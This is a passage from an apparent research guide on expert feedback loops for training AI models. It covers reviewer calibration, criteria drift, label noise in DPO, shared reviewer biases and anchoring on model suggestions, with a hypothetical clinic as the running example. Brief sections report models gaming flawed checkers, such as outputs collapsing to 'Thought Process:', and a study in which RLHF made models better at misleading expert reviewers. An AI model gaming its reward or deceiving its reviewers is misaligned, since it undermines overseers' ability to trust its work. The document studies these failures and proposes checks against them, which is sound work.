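Only reviewers 5 and 6 improved by clearly more than chance could explain, and even their intervals are too narrow because they treat all the items as independent. Each user message produces 80 items, five about the message and 15 about each of five replies, so 400 items come from only five messages. The paper describes a set of ten messages, which fits if that counts both rounds. One unusually clear message could make a fifth of the second round easier for every reviewer.

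Badawi and colleagues conclude that the gains confirm that the calibration worked. The workshop probably helped, but the students had also had more practice, the second set may have been easier, and no comparison group skipped the workshop. The reviewers who started lowest mostly gained most. They had the most to learn, but some may also have scored low in the first round by chance. A better test would start half the reviewers on each set and give the workshop to only some of them.

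Calibration has limits elsewhere too. The three psychiatrists still disagreed widely after theirs, and agreement in the VERA-MH study didn't rise with repeated feedback.

Agreement figures also depend on which scores count as a match. For six of the 20 attributes, Badawi and colleagues counted certain neighbouring scores as the same, such as "partially accurate" and "accurate" empathy. This raised average agreement between pairs of the remaining reviewers from 69.3% to 75.6%.

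Agreement with the reference was lowest on the five yes-or-no questions, at 73.3%. This may be because questions such as "Is the response directive?" leave too much to the reviewer's judgment. The researchers instead attribute it to the prevalence effect, which seems less likely because that effect lowers kappa, and these are raw percentages, which usually rise when one answer is rare. "Yes" wasn't rare in the main study either, averaging more than half of the answers.

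### Dropping a reviewer

The researchers excluded reviewer 7, who had the lowest overall match and was the only one whose match declined. They report an average match of 78.8% and an average gain of 4.6 points for the remaining six. With all seven reviewers, the figures would be 77.4% and 3.8 points.

The researchers had good reason to exclude reviewer 7, who ranked among the top five less than 1% of the time when they resampled the calibration messages. But reviewer 6 had the lowest score after the first round and then gained 7.8 points, so a team that dropped its weakest member after that round would have lost a reviewer who went on to improve. Reviewer 7's fall of 0.9 points is also far too small to show that this reviewer was getting worse.

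Excluding the lowest scorer raises the average even when all reviewers are equally good, because someone always comes last by chance. With seven equally accurate reviewers who each judge 400 independent items, it would raise the average by about half a percentage point. The effect can be larger when a small panel measures agreement among its own members. In the clinic's batch of 100, 14 replies split the panel. If C was the lone dissenter on 10 of them, dropping C would raise average agreement between pairs from 91% to 96%, whether C was careless or the only one who had spotted the dangers. A clinic that has to exclude a reviewer should use one set of replies to choose whom to exclude and another to measure agreement, and report the figures with and without that person.

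Matching a reference answer doesn't prove a reviewer right either. The experts who wrote the rubric also set the reference answers, so a high match shows that the students learned those experts' interpretation. If that interpretation is mistaken, students who repeat the mistake still count as agreeing. For example, the study's risk score treats small signals of listening, such as "mhm", as a sign of risk, on the theory that they encourage attachment to the chatbot. Perfect agreement on whether a reply contains "mhm" wouldn't show that it harms anyone. Badawi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured patterns in replies, not changes in users.

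Two rounds at the start also can't show whether the standard held during the 163 hours of annotation in the main study.

### A year of direct and indirect feedback

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators from May 2024 to May 2025. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model retrieves passages from a collection of documents and bases its answer on them. The annotators wrote conversations to test such systems by asking questions, marking which passages were relevant, searching for better ones and correcting the model's answers.

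Seven annotators worked at IBM, the researchers' company, and could ask questions by chat or video call. Another 40 worked for an outside annotation firm, and all their questions and feedback went through an intermediary. The researchers wanted difficult conversations, so they counted it as a good sign when a model's answer needed editing or the conversation drew on many different passages.

| | Pilot, indirect contact | Pilot, direct contact | Main task, indirect contact | Main task, direct contact |
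|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Share of answers edited | 28% | 41% | 71% | 92% |
| Different relevant passages per turn | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Accepted at final review | – | – | 69% | 87% |

In the pilot, both groups wrote conversations that were too easy. Because two separate groups made the same mistake, the instructions were probably the cause. The researchers revised them, added examples, and built hints and a final checklist into the software. Both groups then did much better, so even indirect feedback seems to have worked, although the new software features may also have helped. The outside firm had also rejected 309 of its group's 800 conversations before the researchers counted the rest.

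The annotators with direct contact, the internal group, took 60 to 75 minutes per conversation, and the outside group took 30 to 45. If the conversations that reached final review were typical, only about 42% of the outside group's original 800 would have passed both checks. On that assumption, with rejected work and 30 to 45 minutes of final review included, each accepted conversation took roughly 2 hours 20 minutes from the outside group and 2 hours from the internal group, even though the internal conversations were longer.

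The study can't show how much of the difference came from the contact. The internal group had more experience and earned an hourly wage, while the others earned money only for accepted conversations. Internal annotators also did the final review and may have preferred their own group's work. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge these problems. The study also measured the quality of written conversations, so it provides only indirect evidence about how consistent verdicts are.

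Its survey suggests that practice can't replace feedback. All seven internal annotators put the steps of the task in the right order, but three of the ten outside annotators who had written more than 100 conversations did not. Someone who misunderstands an instruction can become more consistent with practice while still making the same mistake.

### Criteria drift

Reviewers sometimes change their standard because they have learned something. Shreya Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria partly by grading. Some criteria also seem to depend on which outputs people see, which would make it impossible to write a complete rubric in advance.

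Suppose clinician A starts with no rule about telling patients when to seek urgent care, and approves 12 drafts that don't mention it. Then she reads one that tells a patient with a chest infection to call an ambulance if his breathing gets worse, and realises that the earlier drafts should have included similar advice. She rejects the next 18 drafts that lack it. Her new standard is better, but her labels are now inconsistent. A reward model trained on them would give such drafts a 40% chance of approval (12 out of 30), although A would now reject every one.

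Criteria drift can also make an improving model look worse. Suppose the panel approved 90% of drafts in the first round and approves 80% of the new model's drafts in the fifth. If the panel re-judges the first-round drafts today and approves only 70%, the clinic can separate the two changes:

change in the model = approval of new drafts today − approval of old drafts today = 80% − 70% = +10 points

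change in the standard = approval of old drafts today − approval of old drafts then = 70% − 90% = −20 points

Without the re-judging, the clinic would see a fall of 10 points and might discard a better model.

Later projects show that a standard can take months to settle. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two experts who quickly drafted a codebook, a rubric for labelling text, to classify what tutors say to students. They then spent six months labelling transcripts, discussing disagreements in weekly meetings and revising the codebook. In another project the paper cites, three experts labelled about 500 policy paragraphs a week for three months, revising their rules as they went.

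Repeated revision doesn't guarantee a better standard. In an earlier experiment that He and colleagues mention, 20 people repeatedly revised a prompt for labelling data without reference answers to check against. After four or more attempts, only 9 had improved the accuracy of the labels.

### Whether reviewers agree with themselves

Researchers measure a reviewer's self-consistency by showing the reviewer some outputs twice and calculating agreement between the two sets of verdicts, as they would for two people. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) did this in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, using an AI assistant that AstraZeneca uses to design molecules and plan how to make them. Five experts in AI for chemistry scored the assistant's answers to 30 questions, five of which appeared twice. They judged each answer for completeness, relevance,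 clarity and staying within the assistant's intended scope.

Repeating the review gave 100 pairs of verdicts (five experts, five questions, four qualities). The experts repeated their own verdict 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. The average weighted kappa between different experts was 0.59.

These two figures roughly indicate why the experts disagreed. Kappa with quadratic weights behaves much like a share of variance. On that reading, 59% of the variance came from differences between answers that the experts agreed on, 10% (0.69 − 0.59) from lasting differences of opinion between experts, and the remaining 31% from experts' inconsistency with themselves. Inconsistency would then account for about three quarters of the apparent disagreement between experts. Having the same expert judge everything twice would raise reliability from 0.59 to about 0.70, nearly as much as adding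 a second expert would (0.74).

This estimate is uncertain because self-consistency was measured on only five questions and the researchers may have used different weights. The repeated questions were in the same set of 35, so experts who finished it in one sitting may have remembered some of their earlier answers, which would inflate measured self-consistency. Repeating the questions after several months would also pick up any drift in the experts' judgments.

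The experts also kept disagreeing about scope, which the overall figures don't show. One expert marked only one of the 30 answers as falling short of the intended scope, while another marked 13. Random mistakes are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Granqvist and colleagues attribute it to different interpretations of the rubric, although its definitions were on screen throughout.

A judge can be highly self-consistent and still inaccurate. The researchers ran each of four language models three times on the same questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with itself almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.91). Yet it was stricter than the experts' majority in all seven cases where they differed on completeness, and more generous in all four where they differed on clarity. In two of the completeness cases, the expert noted the same missing column as the model but still called the answer complete.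 The model had followed the rubric's wording, while the experts had judged whether the answer was useful.

When a clinic repeats old items, the direction of the changed verdicts is as informative as their number. If the repeats contain equal numbers of approvals and rejections, an inconsistent reviewer should change about as many verdicts in each direction. If six verdicts change, inconsistency alone would move them all in the same direction only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). With five changes, this would happen about 6% of the time, so a handful of repeats can only detect a large drift. One-sided changes are weaker evidence of drift if nearly all the repeated items were originally approved, because most changes would then be towards rejection anyway.

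### Using disagreement to revise the rubric

He and colleagues tested a quicker way to find the gaps in a codebook. They gave the experts' earliest version to six language models, which used it to label 6,595 new utterances from tutoring sessions. Where the models disagreed most, the researchers suspected that the instructions were unclear. They scored disagreement from the share *p* of models choosing each label:

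disagreement = −(sum of *p* × log₂ *p*) / log₂(number of models)

The score is 0 when all the models choose the same label and 1 when they all choose different ones. For six models that can only approve or reject, an even split gives the maximum score of 0.39.

The experts then helped revise the codebook by editing changes that a language model proposed, answering its questions about the rules, or labelling the disputed utterances themselves and giving reasons. In the last two cases, a model used the experts' input to rewrite the codebook. The researchers tested each version by having language models apply it and comparing the models' labels with those the experts had agreed on during their six months of work.

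| Codebook | Accuracy of the models' labels |
|---|---|
| Experts' own, after six months | 57.8% |
| Revised from experts' answers to questions (best setting) | 60.5% |
| Revised from experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% |

Having experts label real cases worked better than asking them questions about rules without showing them the transcripts. This is the result to expect from criteria drift, since people may not know their own standard until they see a case. Two automatic methods that revised the instructions without expert help did worse than the original codebook.

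He and colleagues conclude that their approach can shorten months of revision to days. But the experts who gave the feedback already knew the task, so their few hours of work may have drawn on judgement developed over a much longer period. The test also measured how well language models follow a codebook, and people might do better with the experts' own version.

Models can also agree on the wrong answer. If all six approved the reply recommending ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin, this method would not send it to an expert. A clinic that uses the method should therefore send its panel some randomly chosen replies as well. Developers can also direct experts to subjects that the existing training data barely cover, as Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) do in *Thomson*, an account of training models for legal, tax and journalistic work. That should help with missing knowledge, but it won't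 necessarily find ambiguous instructions.

### Keeping the standard steady

Researchers have tested only some of the usual precautions against drift, by comparing results with and without them or before and after they were introduced. The other precautions are sensible, but these studies didn't test how they affect later verdicts.

| Practice | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot the guideline | Tested before and after | Both the IBM annotators and the outside firm's did better after the pilot, but the software changed too |
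| Hold a calibration session | Tested before and after | Average gain of 3.8 points for all seven students, with no comparison group |
| Give reviewers direct contact with the developers | Compared between groups | Higher acceptance, but pay and experience also differed |
| Send experts the cases that divide models | Compared with other ways of revising a codebook | Higher accuracy in one project |
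| Have reviewers judge some of the same items | Recommended | Reveals disagreement between reviewers |
| Hide repeated items in later batches | Recommended | Reveals inconsistency and drift |
| Check agreement during the work | Recommended | Gives the team a chance to correct a problem early |
| Number each version of the rubric | Recommended | Shows which standard applied to each verdict |
| Re-judge old items after a change | Recommended | Separates a change in the model from a change in the standard |

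For the recommended checks, the clinic could include 10 unlabelled replies from the first round and 10 from the previous one in each batch of 100. At three minutes each, these 20 repeats would take each clinician an hour. All three clinicians should judge the same 20 so that the clinic can see whether one of them has drifted or the whole panel has moved together. Over several rounds, the clinic should rotate the old replies so that the clinicians don't recognise them.

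Panel organizers should keep replies that reviewers will judge again out of calibration sessions. Once reviewers have discussed a reply, a changed verdict may reflect that discussion rather than a general change in their standards.

Each verdict needs a date, the reviewer's name and the version of the rubric. If the panel adds a requirement, such as advice on when to seek urgent care, it only has to reread old approvals, because only those can become wrong. If it drops a requirement, it only has to reread old rejections. In a batch with 90 approvals and 10 rejections, rereading would take each clinician half an hour after a requirement is dropped and four and a half hours after one is added. If rereading the approvals would take too long, the developers can leave them out of training, or have a language model find the ones that lack the required advice and ask the panel to judge only those.

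## Experiments on noisy, narrow and influenced feedback

Rereading old verdicts takes clinicians hours, so it helps to know how much harm wrong labels do. Researchers have measured this by corrupting labels on purpose, mostly with simulated reviewers, so that they know which labels are wrong.

### Random errors

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used a large reward model to decide which of two outputs was better. They then flipped the preference in a chosen share of the pairs, trained a small language model on them with DPO, and measured how often its outputs beat those of the same model before this training.

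When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm at 50%, when the labels were random.

The losses accelerate because the number of pairs needed to offset label errors grows faster than the error rate. If random errors flip a share *e* of the labels, the average signal shrinks to 1 − 2*e* of its full strength, and developers need roughly 1 / (1 − 2*e*)² times as many pairs to detect it equally well. That is 1.6 times as many with 10% errors, 2.8 times with 20%, and 25 times with 40%. A clinic with 300 verdicts can't tolerate the loss of signal that Gao and colleagues could with four pairs for each of tens of thousands of prompts.

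Newer models show the same pattern. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, flipped labels in two public datasets and trained two models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. GPT-5 judged how often the results beat the starting model. These are averages over the four combinations of model and dataset:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
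|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 76.0% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| DPO | 76.7% | 69.7% | 59.7% |
| DPO with their correction | 86.3% | 85.0% | 76.8% |

The reward models only chose the best of 20 outputs, so their row isn't directly comparable with the other two. The labels behind the first column also contain errors. Wang and colleagues put the usual error rate in such datasets at 20% to 40%. If a quarter of the labels were already wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random would make 35% wrong, and flipping 40% would make 45% wrong.

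Smaller error rates also reduce performance. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO on partly flipped labels with DPO on the original labels, where a score of 50 would mean no loss. The score was 45.9 with 10% of the labels flipped and 34.5 with 30% flipped.

The correction that Wang and colleagues propose replaces the DPO loss with:

loss = −log[(exp(gap) + *a*) / (exp(gap) + 1)]

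Here the gap is the scaled difference between the two implied rewards, and *a* is the assumed error rate divided by one minus that rate. If *a* is 0, the method is ordinary DPO. If developers assume 20% errors, *a* is 0.25. A pair whose label conflicts with the implied rewards by a gap of 4 then produces an update with 5% of DPO's maximum strength, compared with 98% under ordinary DPO. Training therefore largely ignores labels that conflict strongly with the implied rewards and, like KTO, may do so even when those labels are correct.

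Developers can also discard doubtful pairs. Gao and colleagues found that this didn't help when labels were flipped at random, because errors were just as common among the pairs they kept. It did help when errors were concentrated on pairs of similar quality, even though the best setting discarded more than half the data. However, they measured doubt with the same reward model that defined the right answers, and no clinic has such a model. With A, B and C, the closest substitute would be to leave out replies on which they disagree.

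### Which way the errors go

A single error rate treats wrongly approving a reply and wrongly rejecting one as the same mistake. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models them separately, and Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, describe a useful way to combine them:

*J* = 1 − false approval rate − false rejection rate

The review covers studies of reinforcement learning in which a program or another model checks each output. In theory, when the checker makes random errors, the speed of learning is proportional to *J*, the share of acceptable outputs it approves minus the share of unacceptable ones it approves. The model learns nothing if *J* is 0 and gets worse if *J* is negative. According to the estimates from the clinic's batch of 100, each clinician approves 98% of acceptable replies and 25% of unacceptable ones, so *J* is 0.73. The fake judge that approves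 everything has a *J* of 0, although it would agree with most of the panel's verdicts.

The direction of the errors can matter even when *J* stays the same. In a code-writing experiment by Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with correct feedback. With *J* at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false approvals.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short programs and rewarded it for passing tests. For a random share of the problems, they reversed the test results of every attempt. Training without reversals gave a final score of 89.0. The score stayed within 1 point of that when they reversed results for up to 20% of problems, and was 2 points lower at 30%. At 20%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be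 more than 1 point.

Reviewer errors in a clinic would probably do more harm than the errors in this experiment. Plesner and colleagues chose new problems to corrupt on every pass through the data, so a problem with reversed results on one pass usually had correct ones on the next. When clinician B wrongly rejects a reply, the error stays in the data and affects the model the same way on every pass. B would also misjudge single replies rather than whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual attempts at a rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4, compared with 89.1 when they reversed whole groups and 90.0 without errors, although they ran the individual version only twice.

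Models also differ in how much incorrect feedback they tolerate. In another experiment from the review, one model scored 72% on a mathematics test when the feedback was reversed on 40% of the questions, close to its 76% with correct feedback. A different model collapsed when the feedback was reversed on 30%, so a clinic cannot assume that any particular error rate is safe.

### Errors that reviewers share

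More data helps with random errors because they cancel out, but not with a mistake that most reviewers make. Suppose developers collect verdicts on many similar pairs of replies, and one reply in each pair is clearly better. The table shows the chance that most of the verdicts favour the worse reply.

| Number of verdicts | Each verdict has a 20% chance of being wrong | Each verdict has a 60% chance of being wrong |
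|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 68% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 85% |
| 101 | Almost 0% | 98% |

An error rate of 60% is more plausible for experts if it only has to apply to one kind of reply. If clinicians reading quickly usually prefer a confident answer to one that asks about other medicines, they could be right 90% of the time overall and still teach the model not to ask. Wang and colleagues' proposed correction can't fix this, because it assumes that reviewers are right more often than wrong on every pair.

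A much smaller bias can matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reviewers who work under the same conditions may lean in the same direction, and that a reward model will learn this lean as if it were a real preference. In its example, reviewers should be evenly divided between two replies but choose one of them 53% of the time, which gives that reply a reward 0.12 points higher. If the two replies were equally likely at first, then by the formula from which DPO is derived, with β at 0.1, the best possible model would produce the favoured reply 3.3 times as often as the other (exp(0.12 / 0.1)), a split of 77 to 23. This result is calculated rather than observed in an experiment, and real training usually stops before it reaches that point.

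Experiments with automated checkers show that training can fail badly when a model learns to exploit a checker's error. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly approved answers containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. In another, a language model acting as judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs came to consist only of the words "Thought Process:".

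Clinicians would notice replies like that at once, so a panel is unlikely to approve them, but it would be slower to notice that a model has learned to sound more certain. The training method also affects how quickly the model learns to exploit such a weakness. Reinforcement learning against a reward model tests thousands of new replies in a single round. DPO and KTO train on a fixed set of verdicts, so the model can exploit a weakness only as fast as the panel approves new replies that contain it.

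Some habits that reviewers share do no harm. If reviewers compare two replies, being strict about both doesn't change which one wins. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends this to graded comparisons such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Its method learns from the data how large a difference in reward each grade represents. If the whole panel rarely uses "significantly better", those thresholds can shift without changing which reply has the higher reward.

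Severity matters more when a model has to predict the ratings themselves. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) trained a model on simulated people's ratings and replaced some of those people with biased raters. The most damaging faults included ratings up to 2 points too high or too low and ratings squeezed into a narrow part of the scale.

Real errors probably fall between the two extremes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that errors are concentrated in complex or ambiguous prompts because people disagree most on them. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulated errors that depend on the item, and DPO was one of the two methods they harmed most. A panel may therefore have a low overall error rate but produce poor labels for the messages that clinicians find hardest.

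### Whether the model learns the task or the reviewers

A model can also learn the habits of particular people. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested this on three datasets that crowd workers wrote to measure language understanding. They trained a model on examples from some workers and tested it on examples from others. For comparison, they also split the data at random, so that the same people wrote both the training and the test examples.

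On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for unfamiliar workers in all five groups tested. Results were mixed on the other two datasets. On the largest, with about 400,000 examples, accuracy fell in three of the five groups, by at most 5 points.

Geva and colleagues tested whether accuracy was lower for unfamiliar workers only because they wrote harder questions. They moved between 10% and 30% of one worker's examples into the training data and removed other examples to keep its size the same. On the two smaller datasets, accuracy on that worker's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points. A few examples wouldn't make hard questions so much easier, so the model must have learned something about how that person wrote.

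The problem is worse with prolific workers, because learning their habits reduces a model's training loss more. A quirk in one example out of a thousand hardly affects the loss, but the busiest OpenBookQA worker wrote 24% of the questions. A separate model trained to recognise authors identified this worker's questions with an F1 score of 0.8. Each clinician on a panel of three supplies an even larger share, a third of the verdicts.

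The size of the loss may not carry over to such a panel. The crowd workers wrote the text, so their wording could identify them. A clinician's edits and critiques also contain their wording, but an approval adds none. Approvals can still identify a reviewer if clinicians see different kinds of message. Suppose A reviews prescription renewals and approves 95% of the drafts, while C reviews questions about symptoms and approves 75%. If the drafts are equally good and C is just stricter, a reward model will learn that replies about symptoms are worse. More verdicts from the same two people would reinforce the error. Giving each clinician a random mix of messages removes this problem and requires no extra reviews.

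A model trained on labels from the people who also labelled the test doesn't always do best on it. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Six crowd workers supplied both the 3,800 training labels and the test answers, an arrangement Geva and colleagues warn against. Models trained on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 still did better on that test than models trained on the workers' labels. The extra labels seem to have outweighed any advantage from familiar reviewers. The test also reflected more than the six workers' shared habits, since an independent expert agreed with their majority on 88% of a sample of 120 comments.

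The clinic could run a version of Geva and colleagues' test. It would train a reward model on A's and B's verdicts, measure how well it predicts C's, then repeat the test with A left out, and again with B left out. Some loss of accuracy is inevitable because the clinicians disagree with one another. A loss much larger than their ordinary disagreement would suggest that the model had learned A's and B's habits. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) instead built a separate model from each clinical expert's labels of intensive-care data. The clinic's 100 verdicts per person would be too few for that.

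### When reviewers see a model's suggestion

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how seeing a model's suggestions first affects the labels people choose. Crowd workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some workers saw no suggestions. Some saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, with or without a note that they came from AI, and others saw them already highlighted on the form.

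| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested themes that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| Suggested themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority (text suggestions) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

People who saw suggestions felt more confident but worked no faster. With suggestions, the majority labeled 19 conversation excerpts as showing someone basing a decision about vaccination on data, compared with 4 without suggestions.

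GPT-4's higher score is poor evidence that it labels well, because its own suggestions had influenced the answers. The agreement between the five people is also weaker evidence than it seems, since they had all seen the same list. This holds even if the suggestions were right. The study doesn't show that they were wrong, and they may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked among the 20.

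Schroeder and colleagues suspect that crowd workers may be especially easy to influence, but they didn't test experts. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* gives some support to this suspicion, citing earlier research that people with less training, experience and confidence are more likely to accept a machine's false recommendations. That is reassuring for a panel of specialists, but the remark is about wound care, and the study didn't test it. Even if specialists are less susceptible, they can still be influenced, particularly at the end of five hours of reading.

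Even a modest influence could do a lot of damage without showing up in the panel's observed agreement. Suppose the clinic's form has "approve" already selected, and each clinician independently leaves it there without thinking on 30% of the replies. Using the earlier estimates of how the clinicians judge, the figures would change like this:

| | Clinicians judge every reply | "Approve" left in place on 30% |
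|---|---|---|
| Pairs giving the same verdict | 91% | 91% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Unacceptable replies approved by the majority | 16% | 46% |

The majority would approve about three times as many unacceptable replies, but observed agreement would hardly change. Kappa would fall, though the clinic might attribute the drop to the prevalence effect. Leaving the form blank and hiding any verdict a model has suggested is safer.

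Reviewers in a loop still have to see the draft, which may also influence them. A clinician who reads a fluent reply about a cough may not think of a question that the reply leaves out. For a small sample, the clinic could ask reviewers to note what a good reply needs before they open the draft. The tax-law experts in the study by Piccioli and colleagues similarly listed the issues in each judgment before reading the model's list.

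### Polished answers and false approvals

Reviewers can also approve a response because of its style when its content doesn't deserve approval. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train several reward models, and counted how often certain stylistic features appeared in the preferred and rejected responses. The counts were unequal, so a reward model trained on the data could learn to treat style as a sign of quality. The paper also compared people's choices with reward models' choices on responses altered to change a single feature. This comparison is more informative than the counts because, in ordinary data, a well-presented answer may also have better content.

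*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is closer to a clinic's situation because its researchers recruited reviewers with relevant expertise. The reviewers judged a model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks from before and after RLHF. A computer could determine which answers were correct, so the researchers could count false approvals, the wrong answers that reviewers accepted as right. For a fair comparison, they counted these only on questions that both versions of the model had got wrong. They report that the training made the model better at misleading people, so reviewers accepted more wrong answers.

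This is a serious problem for a review loop, because everyone hopes to see the approval rate rise. If approvals go from 80% to 90% over five rounds, the model may be better, or its mistakes may be harder to spot. We can't tell which from the clinicians' agreement, since all three can be convinced by the same mistake.

The clinic can check by adding replies it knows are wrong. In each round, a pharmacist could take 20 of the current model's drafts and insert a dangerous error into each, such as a drug that interacts with something the patient already takes. The drafts should come from the current model because errors in an older, clumsier style would be easier to catch. The clinicians should know that the batches sometimes contain such replies, but not which ones, and the developers must remove them before training. Twenty replies are enough to reveal a serious problem but not a gradual one.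 If the panel approved 2 of the 20, its actual rate of false approvals could be from about 3% to 30%, so the clinic would have to combine several rounds to see a trend.

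## Reports from loops run with experts

A loop in everyday use has to fit around the experts' existing work. *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* (Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech, 2025) describes a loop built into homework grading in a large probability course at Stanford. The experts were teaching assistants, who write comments on students' homework. The researchers ran the loop in two offerings of the course, the first with 330 students and 15 assistants, the second with 289 students and 13 assistants.

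### A model that learned from grading

For each student's answer, the assistant saw two suggested comments. One came from the researchers' own model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the other from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant could send one unchanged, edit it, or write a new comment. The suggestions did not affect the student's grade.

The researchers turned these actions into preference pairs. If the assistant sent a suggestion unchanged, it counted as preferred to the other one. If she edited a suggestion or wrote her own comment, her text counted as preferred to both suggestions, which made two pairs. After each assignment, the researchers trained their model with DPO on the new pairs, 1,408 on average, and used the new version to write suggestions for the next assignment. Training took about seven hours on three graphics processors.

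| Round | Chose the researchers' model | Chose GPT-4o | Wrote their own | Researchers' model, as a share of chosen suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 16.3% | 71.2% | 43% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 21.1% | 49.2% | 58% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 14.8% | 68.9% | 52% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 13.8% | 58.7% | 67% |

The first-round model had trained only on staff comments from earlier terms, not on preference pairs. The fourth round is missing because a bug hid the students' equations from both models, and only two problems supplied data.

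Because a rewritten comment produced two pairs and a chosen suggestion only one, an assistant's own text was the preferred one in at least 66% to 83% of pairs, depending on the round. The model therefore learned mostly by imitating the assistants' writing, and only partly from their choices between suggestions. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that DPO made a model worse when the preferred answers were completely new texts. That doesn't seem to have happened here, perhaps because the first model had already trained on staff comments.

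The last column is the fairest measure of progress. The same assistant judged both suggestions for the same student's answer, and GPT-4o was a fairly steady baseline because the researchers never trained it. Their model's share rose from 43% to 67% overall, though it didn't rise in every round.

Each assignment had two to four problems, and one assistant graded each problem, so each round's verdicts came from at most four people, although the course employed at least 13 assistants. In a round with three problems, one assistant who always preferred her own wording would cause a third of all answers to be recorded as "wrote their own". Since no two assistants judged the same suggestions, nobody can calculate how much they agreed, or tell whether an assistant was strict or the models did badly on her problem. Woodrow and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that no problem appeared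 twice.

### Judging a loop by its own panel

For a cleaner comparison, the researchers asked ten current or former course staff to judge comments on answers that were new to their models. Each judge read 20 pairs of comments for each of three problems, without knowing their source. Each pair contained one comment from GPT-4o and one from either the first model or the fourth-round DPO model.

The judges preferred the DPO model's comments 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2%, and considered neither suitable for students in the other 3.0%. They also rated the DPO model's comments more insightful, at 3.13 out of 5 against 2.79 for GPT-4o. The first model scored 2.82, which suggests the preference pairs helped more than the old comments had, although the DPO model had also seen more of the course. When judges favoured the DPO model, they usually said its comments were more specific and encouraging,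 while those who favoured GPT-4o found it clearer and more concise.

The p-value for the preference is 0.007. If the test treated every choice as independent, the result is less certain than this value implies, because ten people made all the choices and the answers came from only three problems.

The judges also belonged to the staff whose preferences had trained the model. This suited the researchers' question, since they wanted to match the taste of a particular teaching team. But at most four assistants graded any one assignment, so at least six of the ten judges had no part in the latest round of training pairs. The model is therefore more likely to have learned something the staff share, and not just the habits of a few graders.

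A taste that the staff share can still be a poor guide to what helps students. Woodrow and colleagues had GPT-4o score the comments against a rubric from earlier research, with 1 as the best score:

| Quality | DPO model | GPT-4o | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Correctness | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Suggests an improvement | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Overall | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

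The trained model's comments were warmer than the teachers' but suggested an improvement only half as often, although the human judges had praised their actionable suggestions. This may be because earlier researchers designed the rubric for wrong answers, while these students also gave right ones, and because the assistants may have written their own comments mainly when a student needed correcting. But the figures would be the same if the model had learned that assistants like pleasant comments. More verdicts from the same staff can't show which explanation is right, but the researchers could find out by checking whether students who received the model's comments corrected their mistakes. They acknowledge that they did not measure effects on learning.

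An easier check would be to compare the preferences of judges who had supplied training pairs with those of judges who had not. If only the first group preferred the DPO model, the model would have learned those people's habits. A clinic could ask a clinician who has never sat on the panel to compare the old and new versions. It could also count how often patients write back because a reply didn't answer their question.

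In the blind test, judges considered both comments unsuitable only 3% of the time, yet during the deployment assistants wrote their own comments for more than half of the answers in three of the four rounds. An assistant may prefer to send a different comment even when the suggested one is suitable. A clinic that reports the share of drafts its panel approves should therefore also report how many drafts clinicians use.

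### Better answers from unchanged models

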